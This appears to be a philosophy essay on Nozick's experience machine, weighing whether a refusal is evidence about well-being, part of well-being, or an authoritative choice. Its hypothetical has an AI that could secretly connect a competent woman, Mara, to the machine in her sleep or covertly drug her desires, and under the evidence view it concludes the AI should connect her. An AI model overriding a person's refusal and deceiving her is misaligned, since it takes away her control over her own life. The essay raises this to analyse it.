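# Refusing the Experience Machine: Evidence About Well-Being or a Choice Others Must Respect

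## The offer, the refusal and three ways to read it

The experience machine is a thought experiment about well-being, or how good a life is for the person living it. Readers imagine a device that can give them any experiences they like while they believe that everything is really happening, and then say whether they would connect themselves to it for life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that most people refuse, with 84 percent doing so in one survey and 71 percent in another. Philosophers have mostly used that answer against hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain affect well-being. But a refusal is also a choice, and anyone with the power to ignore it, such as a government, a doctor or an AI, has to decide how to read it. It could be evidence about what is good for the person, part of what is good for her, or a choice that others must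 respect whatever is good for her.

### Nozick's two machines

In *The Experience Machine*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists who could use electrodes to give you the complete experience of finishing a great novel or getting to know a new friend while you floated in a tank. The passage runs to four paragraphs of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, a work of political philosophy, and looks like a digression there. It has become perhaps the book's most widely discussed passage, according to *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011).

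Nozick's 1974 offer is for life. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, live through them without knowing that you are in the tank, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside and look after them. Nozick also told readers to ignore the question of who would service the machines, and not to let a few moments of distress beforehand put them off. Some people who refused this version told the philosopher Weijers that coming out every two years would be depressing, which is a fair complaint but unrelated to whether they value living in reality.

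Nozick revised the thought experiment in *The Examined Life* (1989). The choice is now whether to enter the machine for the rest of your life, and once inside you do not remember having entered. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines to everybody, which removes worries about sinister operators and duties to others. An optional random device keeps some uncertainty in the programme for those who would find a scripted life dull. Later retellings, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, explicitly rule out a breakdown. Nozick did not object to a short visit, which might teach you something or give you acceptable pleasures in limited doses. He was asking whether a life inside the machine would be the very best life, or tie for best, not whether it would be better than a life of torture.

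In 1974 Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to plug in. First, people want to do certain things, and not just have the experience of doing them. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in the tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly, neither kind nor cruel. Nozick called plugging in a kind of suicide. Third, the machine confines people to a world that other people made, with no contact with anything deeper. He then imagined more machines to supply what the first one lacked. A transformation machine would turn you into the sort of person you want to be, and a result machine would produce whatever results you would have produced in the world. What disturbed him most was that these machines would live people's lives for them. He concluded that something matters to us besides our experiences, and guessed that we want to live our own lives, in contact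 with reality.

In the 1989 version, Nozick goes further, writing that contact with reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. If he is right, a person who refuses the machine is responding to a value that exists independently of her refusal.

Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, sets out the argument in two premises. Hedonism implies that plugging in would be best for a person, but plugging in would not be best for her, so hedonism is false. On this reading, asking people what they would choose only helps them see the second premise, and one could instead ask directly whether the life is best. Feldman, himself a hedonist, has objected that no such argument appears in the 1974 text, where Nozick discusses what matters to us and never mentions welfare. Bramble replies by citing the 1989 text, where Nozick says explicitly that he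 is asking a question of value. That seems to settle at least what the later Nozick meant.

Nozick's argument requires only that machine life is not the best life. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, stresses that one can hold this view without thinking machine life bad. Her students often say that a homeless orphan in a slum, with little hope of anything better, might do well to plug in. They may be right, but that would not refute Nozick's argument.

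### What the machine lacks, on three theories

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. Desire theorists say it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants or, in a more careful version, what she would want if she knew the facts. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person for reasons other than the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy.

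Hedonism implies that life in the machine would be very good for you. On a desire theory, that depends on what you want. A desire is satisfied only if the thing you want happens, so, as Hawkins points out, someone who longs to visit Japan and has perfect Japan-like experiences in a tank has a frustrated desire, even though she never learns of it. But the few people who want only the experiences would do very well inside. On a list theory, the answer depends on which goods are on the list. The machine is bad for knowledge and presumably for friendship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions autonomy, meaning the informed and reflective living of one's own life for oneself. If somebody else put you in the tank, you would seem to lose that too.

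### Three strange lives that are easy to confuse

Wireheading means producing pleasure by stimulating the brain directly, without the activities that usually cause it. Nozick's floater also has electrodes attached to her brain, but the experience machine gives her a whole false life, while the wire supplies only pleasure. A wirehead may know what is being done to her brain and believe nothing false. The objection about deception therefore no longer applies, but the objection about doing nothing is stronger, because she does not even seem to herself to be doing anything.

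The closest case anyone has put to survey respondents is a pill, devised by Hindriks and Douven, that changes how a person feels but not how she perceives the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a different question from Nozick's. His readers choose between pleasure and reality, while people offered the pill choose between pleasure and feelings that fit their situation.

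A simulated life shared with other real people differs from the machine in the opposite direction. Nozick considered a version in which everyone floats in the same tank and receives a matching piece of one illusion. He found it less objectionable, but still objectionable. In a version that goes well beyond his, the people inside make genuine choices, talk to one another and know that the scenery is artificial. They can keep promises, betray friends and be brave. Of Nozick's reasons against the tank, only the third still applies, which is that people built the place. Many people who refuse the machine might accept this life, so we shouldn't treat a refusal of one of these lives as a refusal of the others. Unless stated otherwise, the offer discussed below is the machine itself, alone and for life.

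### Mara says no

Suppose an AI offers Mara the 1989 machine. She is competent, meaning she can understand, weigh and make this particular decision, whether or not she makes it wisely. She has all the facts about the machine that anyone could give her. Her life is decent and ordinary, and nobody depends on her, since everyone she knows has the same offer. The AI is trustworthy and the machine works.

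The AI could also connect her without her consent while she sleeps. As Bramble observes of a similar case, it would then not need to tamper with her memory. She would wake inside the machine, remember refusing the offer, and believe that the AI had respected her answer.

She says no. She may have Nozick's reasons, or the one Hawkins gives in her own case, that going in would mean never learning what happens to the people she loves. Hawkins says she would want to know this whether or not knowing it was good for her, so a sensible person could refuse and be worse off for it.

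We can assume either that nobody, including the AI, knows whether Mara would be better off in the machine, or that she would be better off and the AI knows it. "Better off" has to take everything into account, including whatever she loses when somebody puts her in a life she refused. Otherwise, the second assumption wouldn't settle whether she would be better off overall.

The AI could read her answer as evidence about what is good for her. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Ronald Dworkin (1986) asked, about patients with dementia, why we should ever respect a decision that we believe is bad for the person making it. One popular answer, which he called evidentiary, is that people generally know their own interests better than anyone else does. We often think someone is making a mistake, and we are usually wrong, so people do better in the long run if we let them decide for themselves.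 The evidence view, as this text uses the term, holds that, apart from the harm that overriding it causes, a refusal matters only as a fallible sign of what is good for the person.

Dworkin did not think this was nearly enough. Many smokers agree that smoking is bad for them, and we let them smoke. A patient may turn down treatment she knows she needs because she thinks others need it more. Neither has made an error about her own interests for us to defer to. He preferred to say that the right to decide lets each person shape a life by her own values, even when those values are not ours and even when the result is worse for her. This is one form of the authority view, on which a competent refusal settles what others may do, whether or not refusing is good for the person. (Dworkin ties the right to a general capacity to run one's life by a coherent set of values, and not to skill at a particular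 decision. Mara has both, so for her the difference is idle.)

The third reading is the ingredient view, which is easy to miss because it resembles the other two. On this view, putting Mara in a life she refuses is itself part of what makes that life worse for her. Her refusal contributes to the loss as well as being a sign of it, but a large enough benefit can still outweigh that loss. Dworkin accepts something close to this in an endnote, where he assumes that forcing a person can serve her best interests overall even after one counts her lost autonomy against them.

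| | Nobody knows whether Mara would be better off | Mara would be better off, with everything counted |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence view | Her no is a reason to think the machine would be worse for her. Leave her out, unless better evidence points the other way. | Her no pointed the wrong way. It gives the AI no further reason to leave her out. |
| Ingredient view | Her no adds a definite cost to an uncertain prospect. Leave her out, unless the likely gain is large. | The cost is real and the gain exceeds it. Connecting her is good for her. |
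| Authority view | Leave her out. | Leave her out. |

Some made-up numbers help to distinguish the first two rows. Suppose the machine would add ten units to Mara's well-being if she were willing. On the evidence view, once we know that figure, her unwillingness subtracts nothing, except perhaps for some passing distress. On the ingredient view, it might subtract three, so she still gains seven. It might instead subtract twelve, so she loses two and the second assumption is false of her, however lovely the experiences. Anyone who holds the ingredient view and thinks unwillingness subtracts a great deal will therefore say that the right-hand column hardly ever describes a real person. That is a substantial claim about well-being and needs an argument.

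The authority view makes no claim about well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of what is good for people has no direct moral implications, and that one can combine a highly élitist theory with a strict ban on paternalism (acting for another person's good without treating that person's will as decisive). A hedonist can therefore think that Mara is refusing the best life anyone has ever offered her and still think that the AI must respect her refusal.

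### Why the three views usually agree

In ordinary life one rarely has to choose between these views. Suppose someone turns down a job, a marriage proposal or a move to another city. She knows her own tastes and history far better than her advisers do. If they forced her, she would resent it, probably for years, and the resentment would spoil whatever they were trying to give her. So a person who cares only about her welfare won't interfere, and neither will a person who thinks the decision is hers regardless. One exception is Dworkin's Jehovah's Witness, who refuses a blood transfusion and will die without it. A doctor who thinks only of welfare as he understands it may well want to give it anyway. People in medicine have had to think hard about refusal for this reason.

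The machine separates the views much more thoroughly. Mara has never been in one, and neither has anybody she could ask. Dworkin doubted that people are good judges of their own interests in circumstances they have never encountered. He had in mind healthy people who write instructions for their own dementia, but his doubt applies to the tank at least as well. Mara's usual advantage over her advisers in judging her own interests shrinks, and an AI that had studied her closely might know more about how she would fare than she does. There would be no resentment either, because she would never find out. And since the arrangement lasts for life, she would never come out and say whether she was glad.

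Under the first assumption, someone who holds the evidence view can easily still tell the AI to leave Mara alone. Under the second, he might appeal to a general policy. AIs that think they know better will often be wrong, so none of them should act on that belief, including the one that happens to be right. That may be an excellent policy, but it keeps Mara out of the tank because of the mistakes other AIs would make about other people, rather than because she refused.

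## Refusal as evidence about what is good for a person

John Stuart Mill based part of his argument in *On Liberty* (1859) on the claim that people usually judge their own interests better than outsiders do. He argued that outsiders who overrule someone rely on general presumptions that may be false or may not fit her case.

Mara's refusal is also stronger evidence because she gives up so much by refusing. She likes pleasure as much as anyone does, and the machine would give her more of it than she could get anywhere else, so she presumably sees a strong reason to refuse. An observer who can't see that reason should at least suspect that it exists.

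### From refusing the machine to the value of reality

Bramble's two-premise argument against hedonism does not mention anyone refusing to plug in. Refusals matter once a hedonist asks why anybody should accept the second premise, that plugging in would not be best for a person. The quickest answer is that most reasonable people value contact with reality as well as pleasure, so contact with reality is good for people in itself, and hedonism is therefore false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the first step because it moves from what people do value to what is valuable. Most of us value wealth, but someone who doesn't care about wealth need not be making a mistake. Adding the premise that whatever most people value for its own sake is good for them would repair the logic, but a hedonist would deny that premise and could point out that whole societies have valued revenge.

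The Encyclopedia's preferred version is an inference to the best explanation, which starts from a fact and accepts the hypothesis that would best explain it. A doctor who sees a rash and a fever can infer measles this way, even though she can't deduce it. Here the fact is that many people care about contact with reality for its own sake, and the hypothesis is that they care about it because it is good for them. Nozick seems to have had this explanation in mind in 1989, when he wrote that we desire contact with reality because it is important.

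The hypothesis explains the refusals only if people had some way of learning about the value. The best candidate is probably the ordinary experience of being fooled. Most adults have enjoyed praise that turned out to be flattery, or trusted a friend who was lying to them. When they find out, they often think that things were already going badly while they still felt fine. The philosopher Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who is happy because he believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they are all deceiving him for their own gain. The usual verdict is that his life is worse than that of a businessman with the same feelings whose family does love him. If that verdict is right, Mara may have learned from cases she knew at first hand that false happiness lacks something, and her refusal applies that lesson to a much larger case.

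The inference can fail in two ways. People may have refused for reasons unrelated to valuing reality, or a rival explanation may account for the refusals better, such as status quo bias (preferring the current state of affairs merely because it is current).

### Three conditions for trusting a preference

Economists face the same problem on a larger scale. Cost-benefit analysis uses what people would pay for a policy to estimate how much it benefits them, which makes sense if being better off is the same as getting what one prefers. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) reject that view of well-being. People sometimes prefer things for the sake of others, and false beliefs can lead even a selfish person to prefer what is worse for her. They argue that economists need only the weaker claim that people's preferences reliably indicate what is good for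 them when they are concerned with their own interests and judge those interests reasonably well.

Hersch's *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* sets out three conditions from Hausman's version of the evidential account: the person has true beliefs about her options, she is good at evaluating what would benefit her, and her choice aims at her own benefit. Suppose someone's drink contains arsenic. If all three conditions hold, she won't drink it, and we can infer that drinking it would be bad for her. But she may not know what arsenic is, or she may be in a state that makes her wrongly think death would be good for her. Or she may drink it knowingly, because her death is the only way to convince the authorities that millions of people's water also contains arsenic. That last choice would not show that arsenic is good for her.

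This account is convenient because an observer can use it without first deciding what well-being is. An AI undecided between hedonism and an objective-list theory could still learn something from Mara's answer, as long as her answer met the conditions.

Many actual refusals don't meet the condition that the person aim at their own benefit. Some of Weijers's respondents said they had responsibilities to others, and philosophers in a study by Löhr mentioned a husband and son they could not ignore, or a girlfriend who would be sad. Nozick had told his readers that nobody would need them. These reasons may be admirable, but they don't show whether the machine would be worse for the people who gave them. Mara has no such duties, though she could still have Hawkins's reason, which is wanting to know what happens to the people she loves.

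In *On Sense and Preference*, Fanciullo distinguishes genuine preferences, which reflect only what attracts or repels a person, from behavioural preferences, which reflect everything that moves her to act. He borrows an example from Hausman in which Jill drinks water with dinner because she has promised her husband to stay sober. She has a genuine preference for wine, but her behavioural preference is for water because it takes account of her promise. Fanciullo links welfare to genuine preferences and choice to behavioural ones.

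Asking people whether they would plug in reveals their behavioural preferences. If Mara longs to enter the machine but refuses because she thinks it would be cowardly, her refusal is like Jill's glass of water, and an observer who cares about her welfare should take the longing into account. Her refusal is much better evidence of what is good for her if finishing her own mediocre novel excites her more than seeming to write a great one. An AI could ask her which of these explains her refusal. But the distinction probably doesn't answer Hawkins's reason, because news of her family can attract a person strongly even if it would do her no good.

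Mara is better informed than the people in the surveys. Weijers's respondents had a description of the machine, but he found that 34 percent of those who refused had rejected some part of it, for instance by worrying that the machine would malfunction. Someone who refuses a machine because it might break is refusing a different offer from the one described. It would be a mistake to discount Mara's refusal as much as those respondents' refusals.

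The remaining condition is good judgement, which Mara's competence does not guarantee. Hausman proposes checking people's judgement against platitudes that most of us accept whatever our theory of well-being, such as that enjoyment makes people better off and illness makes them worse off. This check works for arsenic. But the platitudes conflict in the case of the machine, since most people would agree both that enjoyment is good for you and that being deceived about your whole life is bad for you. Each of these holds when other things are equal, and in the machine they are far from equal.

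Hersch suggests a more charitable reading of Hausman. On this reading, platitudes identify the kinds of situation in which people judge well, and we extend our trust to similar situations that no platitude covers. In one of his examples, it seems reasonable to trust people about whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester, because they have worn clothes all their lives. Nothing Mara has been through resembles the machine, apart from the small deceptions of ordinary life.

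### Judges who have lived both lives

Mill set a stricter test of judgement in *Utilitarianism* (1863). To tell which of two pleasures is more valuable, he argued, we should consult people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, setting aside any feeling of moral obligation, it is the better pleasure. A fool may be content with a fool's pleasures, but he knows only his own side of the question. Mill was a hedonist and meant the test to rank pleasures, but it is natural to try it on whole lives.

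By this standard, neither Mara nor any other refuser is a competent judge. Users of the 1989 machine can't become competent judges either, because they never come out. Users of the 1974 machine come closer, because they lived in the real world before they went in and come out every two years. But Mill also thought that people can lose the capacity for higher pleasures through disuse. Ten hours in the world between two-year stretches of bliss is hardly enough time to judge the world fairly, and we would have some of the same doubts about a user's preference for going back in as we have about an addict's preference for a drug.

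Suppose we could fix that by finding a judge who had recently spent ten years in each life with her faculties intact. She would know how good the bliss feels, which Mara may well underestimate. But she would not have felt the difference between a real friendship and a simulated one, because the two feel the same from the inside. Like Mara, she would know about that difference only from a description of the machine.

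How much Mara's inexperience matters therefore depends on what well-being is. If hedonism is true, she lacks the only kind of knowledge that counts. If contact with reality is good in itself, she understands what she would lose about as well as anybody could, and lacks only a precise sense of what she would gain. That gap still matters, because objective-list theorists usually count pleasure as a good too, and enough of it might outweigh everything else. Even if somebody had passed the test, the result would not have settled the dispute between hedonists and their critics.

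### Two objections to the evidential account

In *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Sarch (2015) objects that Hausman and McPherson have not yet shown self-interested preferences to be reliable enough evidence of well-being, or the best evidence we have. The experience machine is about the worst case for showing this, because nobody has used it and we cannot compare what people wanted with how things turned out, as we can with jobs and marriages. Even if we could, hedonists and their opponents would disagree about which outcomes were successes.

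Someone who holds the evidence view can reply that evidence can be useful without being very reliable. If only one witness saw the accident, we listen to her even though she is sometimes wrong. An observer who starts out undecided about the machine should give some weight to a refusal if people are at least somewhat more likely to refuse when the machine would be worse for them. This reply seems good enough for Mara's AI, but it means that refusals cannot refute a hedonist who is confident on other grounds.

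Hersch's objection is harder to answer. If platitudes can show that people's choices are good evidence of well-being in some circumstances, they can show the same of other measures, such as surveys of life satisfaction or a running total of how people feel from moment to moment. Usually these measures agree, so it doesn't matter which one we use. When they conflict, Hausman's account provides no way to choose between them.

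Hersch's clearest example is a study of colonoscopies by Redelmeier and Kahneman. As he reports it, patients' preferences barely correlated (0.03) with how long the procedure lasted, but correlated much more strongly (0.67) with the average of the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes. Patients would therefore choose a longer procedure, with more total pain, if the pain tailed off at the end, whereas a moment-by-moment measure of happiness ranks the shorter procedure higher.

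Mara prefers to stay out of the machine, but a moment-by-moment measure of well-being favours going in, and if she were surveyed inside the tank, she would report being delighted with her life.

Defenders of the evidence view can partly answer this. Mara's reports from inside would fail the condition about true beliefs, since she would be wrong about nearly everything in the life she was rating. Hersch himself accepts that platitudes can disqualify some reports of satisfaction, and he takes examples from Amartya Sen, including a destitute beggar and a subjugated housewife who judge that their lives are going well. The moment-by-moment measure adds nothing new, because Mara already knew that the machine would give her more pleasure and refused anyway. Of the three measures, only her preference reflects both the pleasure and the unreality.

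A hedonist will object that unreality doesn't belong in the calculation at all. Answering this objection requires a theory of well-being, which Hausman had hoped to do without. Hersch seems right about this. We can treat refusals as evidence while staying neutral between theories, but then we can't use them to overrule a measure that some of those theories support.

Hersch points out that even if relying on people's preferences shows more respect for their autonomy, this gives us no reason to think that preferences are a better measure of well-being. Anyone who defends Mara's refusal by appealing to autonomy has moved to the authority view.

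### What one refusal is worth

Suppose the AI starts out 50 percent confident that the machine would be worse for Mara. Suppose also that 80 percent of people in her position would refuse if the machine were worse for them, and 20 percent would refuse if it were better. If the machine were worse for 100 such people and better for another 100, 80 of the first group and 20 of the second would refuse. The machine would be worse for 80 of the 100 who refuse, so when Mara says no, the AI should become 80 percent confident that it would be worse for her.

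Suppose that some bias makes 70 percent of people refuse even when the machine would be better for them. Then 80 of the 150 refusers are right, or 53 percent. If the bias made 80 percent refuse either way, the figure would be 50 percent. To push it below that, a critic would have to show that people refuse *more* often when the machine would be good for them than when it would be bad, which is a much stranger claim than that they are biased. Discrediting Mara's refusal therefore leaves the AI less sure that the machine is bad for her, but gives it no reason to think that the machine is good for her.

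| Chance that the machine is worse for Mara | If 20% would refuse a better life | If 70% would refuse a better life |
|---|---|---|
| AI starts at 50%, she refuses | 80% | 53% |
| AI starts at 50%, she accepts | 20% | 40% |
| AI starts at 10%, she refuses | 31% | 11% |

The bottom row describes an AI with strong hedonist leanings. Even after an unbiased refusal, it still thinks the machine is probably better for her, and a biased refusal barely changes its view. More surprisingly, the middle row shows that where most people lean towards refusing, an acceptance is better evidence than a refusal, because the person has said yes in spite of the bias.

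This way of handling bias also avoids part of a difficulty that other critics raise. Hausman (2022), in *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare*, accepts that the findings of behavioural economics undermine simple deference to people's preferences. Heutel (2024) argues that the evidential defence does not justify removing behavioural anomalies from people's preferences before analysing their welfare, and that it has implausible implications if the anomalies are left in. In the example, the AI keeps Mara's refusal and gives it less weight, rather than replacing it with the answer she would have given without the bias.

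Anyone who uses refusals as evidence about what is good for people has to know roughly how strongly bias affects those refusals. Asking more people won't necessarily help. If 80 percent of a large sample refuse, the machine may be worse for nearly all of them, or it may be better for them and the bias may be stronger than anyone thought.

Discrediting a refusal can still change what the AI should do. Suppose that Mara would gain ten units of well-being if the machine is better for her and lose five if it is worse. If the probability that it is worse is 80 percent, connecting her has an expected value of minus two, so an AI that cares only about her welfare leaves her out. If discrediting her refusal lowers that probability to 53 percent, the expected value rises to about two, and the same AI connects her. It still thinks the machine is slightly more likely to be worse for her than better,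 but the possible gain is larger than the possible loss, and her refusal is no longer strong enough evidence to offset that difference.

Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, concludes that economic policy in general has "little reason to satisfy preferences" where they are not good evidence of welfare. He also notes that most economists would concede that freedom, rights and justice matter too, so one can agree with him about preferences and still object to connecting Mara. On the evidence view, though, her refusal does not itself give the AI a further reason of that kind.

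Someone who holds this view still has to count the harm that overriding her would do, but owes her nothing more. She might be terrified while it was happening, or spend years resenting it and never trust an AI again. If that harm came to three units, the expected value of connecting her would fall from plus two to minus one, and the AI should leave her out. But this AI can connect her in her sleep without her ever finding out. That would avoid the harm, so on the evidence view the AI should again connect her.

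## Refusal as part of what makes a life worse

On the ingredient view, connecting Mara in her sleep still harms her. She wanted to stay out of the machine and she is in it, which makes her life worse even if she never finds out.

Comparing Mara with Nora, who had the same offer and accepted, isolates this claim. Both women float in tanks, cut off from the world, and have equally blissful lives of equal length. If we already knew how good such a life is for someone like them, the evidence view would give us no reason to think that Mara is worse off than Nora. On the ingredient view, Mara is worse off because she refused this life.

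Most thought experiments about the machine don't test whether a refusal can make a life worse. Hawkins recommends one of Roger Crisp's, in which Molly lives happily in the real world for a century while scientists connect her twin, Polly, to the machine at birth and give her exactly the same experiences. If Molly's life is better, experiences are not all that matters to well-being. But Polly never refuses anything, so comparing the twins can't show whether a refusal matters.

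### Wanting the world and not getting it

Desire theories give the simplest account of Mara's loss. She wants her friends to care about her and her work to be useful to somebody. In the machine neither desire is satisfied, though she believes both are.

Hawkins separates getting what you want from knowing whether you have it. Polly either gets what she wants or doesn't, and either knows this or doesn't, which makes four possible lives. A desire theorist ranks the two lives in which she gets it above the two in which she doesn't, whether or not she knows. Someone who thinks that what matters is knowing the facts of your life ranks the two lives in which she knows above the other two, even if she knows that she failed. When the AI connects Mara secretly, she doesn't get what she wants and doesn't know that she hasn't. A desire theorist thinks this frustrates her wish as much as connecting her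 openly would, while someone who thinks knowledge is what matters thinks the secrecy makes things worse.

In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood counts only genuine desires, not merely behavioural ones, towards well-being. On his version, Mara's loss therefore depends on how strongly the real world attracts her.

Nora's advantage may also be smaller than it looks. In the 1989 version of the machine, she forgets having entered, and she will probably come to want her simulated friends to love her, but they can't. Unless she cares only about experiences, many of her wishes will go unsatisfied too.

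### A life that somebody else arranged

The other form of the ingredient view treats self-direction as good for a person in itself. Suppose a father wants his daughter to join the family firm, so he intercepts and burns every job offer other firms send her. She joins the family firm, likes the work and never learns what he did. A colleague who chose the same job likes it just as much. Many people would say that the daughter's life has gone worse than the colleague's in one respect, because her father made a decision that was hers to make.

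Mill was a hedonist, but he came close to this view in *On Liberty*, where he wrote that a reasonably sensible person's own way of arranging his life is best because it is his own. The view also fits Nozick's complaint that his machines would live people's lives for them.

A hedonist can reply that we are confusing a wrong with a harm. The father treated his daughter badly, and our disapproval of him affects our judgement of how her life went. If the letters had instead been lost in the post, her career would have taken the same course and she would have liked it just as much, but most of us would be much less inclined to say that anything went wrong in her life beyond some bad luck. That suggests that at least part of our original reaction was about the father's conduct, and that part supports the authority view instead.

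The best answer is probably that bad luck limits her options but still leaves her to choose among them, and directing a life consists of choosing among the options one has. A meddling father makes the choice himself and leaves her believing that she made it. If that difference matters to how well her life goes, it matters for Mara too, because the AI that connects her in her sleep does what the father does on a much larger scale.

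Mara would lose self-direction twice, first when the AI overrules her refusal to enter and again when a programme supplies the rest of her life. Nora suffers the second loss too, unless she can still make real choices inside. Only the first loss depends on Mara's refusal, so an ingredient theorist who wants to give the refusal heavy weight can't count the lack of freedom inside the tank towards it.

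### What a person could care about

Both forms tie a person's good to her own attitudes, and many philosophers think that some such tie has to exist. They usually cite Railton (2003), in *Facts and values*, first published in 1986. He held that whatever is intrinsically valuable for someone must be connected with what that person would find compelling or attractive, "at least if he were rational and aware." He thought that denying this would mean accepting "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good."

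In *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, Fanciullo gives the example of Ann, whose job bores her, whose family manipulates her and whose religion shames her. It would be absurd to insist that all three are good for her because work, family and religion are good for most people.

On the philosopher Dale Dorsey's strict reading, something is good for a person only if she values it. Mara's refusal would then matter a great deal, because if she saw no value in artificial bliss, the bliss would not benefit her. But Fanciullo thinks the strict reading goes too far. He imagines someone who spends a lifetime eating, dancing and playing with great enjoyment, but never values the enjoyment. On the strict reading, her life went no better than one spent staring blankly at a wall. Infants, cats and dogs are a further problem, since they don't seem able to value anything in the required sense, but health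 is surely good for them. Fanciullo himself requires only that the person have some positive feeling in connection with the supposed good. A hedonist can accept that, because Mara would greatly enjoy the bliss.

Railton's requirement therefore gives the ingredient view less support than one might hope. Pleasure easily meets the requirement for Mara, who likes pleasure as much as anyone does. The requirement is more useful for explaining why contact with reality might be good for Mara without being good for everybody. The real world attracts her even when she has all the facts. Someone who could never care about it, however well informed, might lose nothing by entering the machine.

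### Wishes with a disreputable history

Suppose a psychologist discovers that Mara wants to stay in the real world only because she is used to it, or because she saw *The Matrix* at an impressionable age. On the evidence view, this makes her refusal weaker evidence, because a wish with that history is a poor guide to where she would be better off. On a simple desire theory, the origin of her desire makes no difference. A man may support a football club because he grew up next to its ground, but he still wants it to win, and when it loses he doesn't get what he wanted.

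A bad process weakens evidence by making it less likely to be accurate. But on a simple desire theory, the football fan's wish isn't a report of anything, so its cause can't make it inaccurate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Silverstein's debunking argument that the pursuit of pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire for reality that seems to conflict with it. Even if he is right, Mara still has the desire for reality, and the machine leaves it unsatisfied.

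It would be different if evidence showed that she never had such a desire. The Encyclopedia also suggests that some people may refuse because the moment of plugging in would be distressing, much as people put off going to the dentist. If that were Mara's only reason for refusing, connecting her in her sleep would spare her what she was trying to avoid.

The self-direction form is about as hard to debunk. People live by tastes and habits they never chose, and a decision that reflects those habits is still theirs. But if a hypnotist had planted Mara's refusal, it would be much harder to call it hers.

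### Informed preferences and the return of debunking

Few defenders of desire theories accept the simple version, since people can want things only because they have false beliefs about them, as when someone wants a drink without knowing it contains arsenic. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes three kinds of theory. The first counts people's actual preferences, the second counts those they can form with accurate information and careful judgement, and the third counts those they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Fumagalli defends the second. He requires preferences to be reasonably well informed and reasonably consistent, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. He holds that welfare consists in satisfying preferences that meet these conditions, and that their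 satisfaction is not just a sign of it.

Debunkers can use the first condition to challenge some refusals. If someone refuses because they fear the machine will break down, overriding their refusal need not frustrate any preference that counts, but Mara doesn't have this fear.

Status quo bias is harder to classify, because a person can have every relevant fact and still favour what she already has. Fumagalli discusses an approach from the economists Bernheim and Rangel, who count one option as better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choice changes with a feature of the situation that is irrelevant to her welfare, they treat it as indeterminate which option is better for her, unless one of the choices comes from a demonstrable misunderstanding.

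Suppose Mara refuses to enter the machine, but would also refuse to leave if she learned she had been inside all her life. If where she starts makes no difference to her welfare, Bernheim and Rangel's approach does not rank either life above the other. Her preference for the real world no longer makes the machine worse for her, but nothing makes it better for her either.

But the starting point may be relevant. Mara has spent decades with particular people in a particular place, and her attachment to them looks like bias only if we have already decided that such attachments shouldn't count. Fumagalli concedes that working out someone's informed preferences usually involves assumptions about what welfare is. To set aside Mara's preference on this theory, a debunker must therefore defend such an assumption as well as show that the preference is biased.

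The economist Robert Sugden and others object that informed-preference theories assume a perfectly rational agent inside each of us, and that there is no reason to believe in one. Fumagalli replies that the theory only sets conditions for preferences to meet, and doesn't need an inner agent to hold them. He also cites experiments in which people were willing to revise inconsistent choices once they noticed the inconsistency. This suggests that the AI could explain the suspected bias to Mara and ask her again before discounting her refusal. If she still refuses, the AI has a much better claim to know her informed preference.

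### Making her want the machine

Philosophers have generally thought that the machine is a problem for hedonists and that desire theorists can ignore it. Bramble questions this, as do Lowe and Stenberg (2017). *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism* argues that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is also one for desire theories. Their first objection closely resembles the familiar one against hedonism. The Internet Encyclopedia makes a similar point about the minority who want to plug in. A desire theory implies that these people would be better off inside, which conflicts with most people's judgement that machine life is not a good life. Defenders of the ingredient view can accept this fairly comfortably, since the view was always meant to treat Nora and Mara differently.

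The second objection is more troubling. Lowe and Stenberg ask whether someone who accepts a desire theory should want to form a desire to plug in. In the ordinary world, many of Mara's desires will go unsatisfied. If a pill made her care only about having certain experiences, and no longer about whether her friends are real, the machine could satisfy nearly all her desires. If a life goes better the more the person gets what she wants, Mara has a strong reason to take the pill, and an AI that cares about her welfare has a reason to give it to her secretly. She would then go into the machine gladly. Most people would probably find this more sinister than connecting her against her will, but on a simple desire theory it seems better for her.

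One reply is that benefiting Mara means satisfying the desires she already has. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, calls this the reactive view. He calls its rival the proactive view, which holds that acquiring new satisfied desires also benefits a person. On the reactive view, the pill does not benefit Mara by creating desires that the machine can then satisfy. But Dietz argues that every precise version of the reactive view he considers has significant drawbacks. One worry is that people often seem to benefit from acquiring new desires. A teenager who discovers that she loves playing the cello had no earlier desire to play it, and it would be odd to say that her new passion can benefit her only by serving desires she had before.

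Forrester's *The desire machine* (2024) raises a parallel problem without a simulation. His machine alters a person's brain so that she wants everything that actually happens. She returns to the real world with no frustrated desires and sinks into lethargy. If we judge the change by her old desires, we avoid recommending the operation, but we also condemn nearly every other change of desire, including those that come with growing up. If we judge it by her new desires, we should favour desires that are easy to satisfy, especially those the world already satisfies.

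Some desire theorists say that a change of desires is rational when it makes a person's existing desires more coherent, and that the operation is too drastic to do this. Forrester answers that an adult's desires are hardly a more coherent version of a five-year-old's. He adds that the theorists' reply shows at most that she shouldn't enter, and still implies that she would be better off if she did. He prefers to weight each satisfied desire by how fitting it is, meaning how much its object is worth wanting for that person. A desire that nothing should ever change would then count for little.

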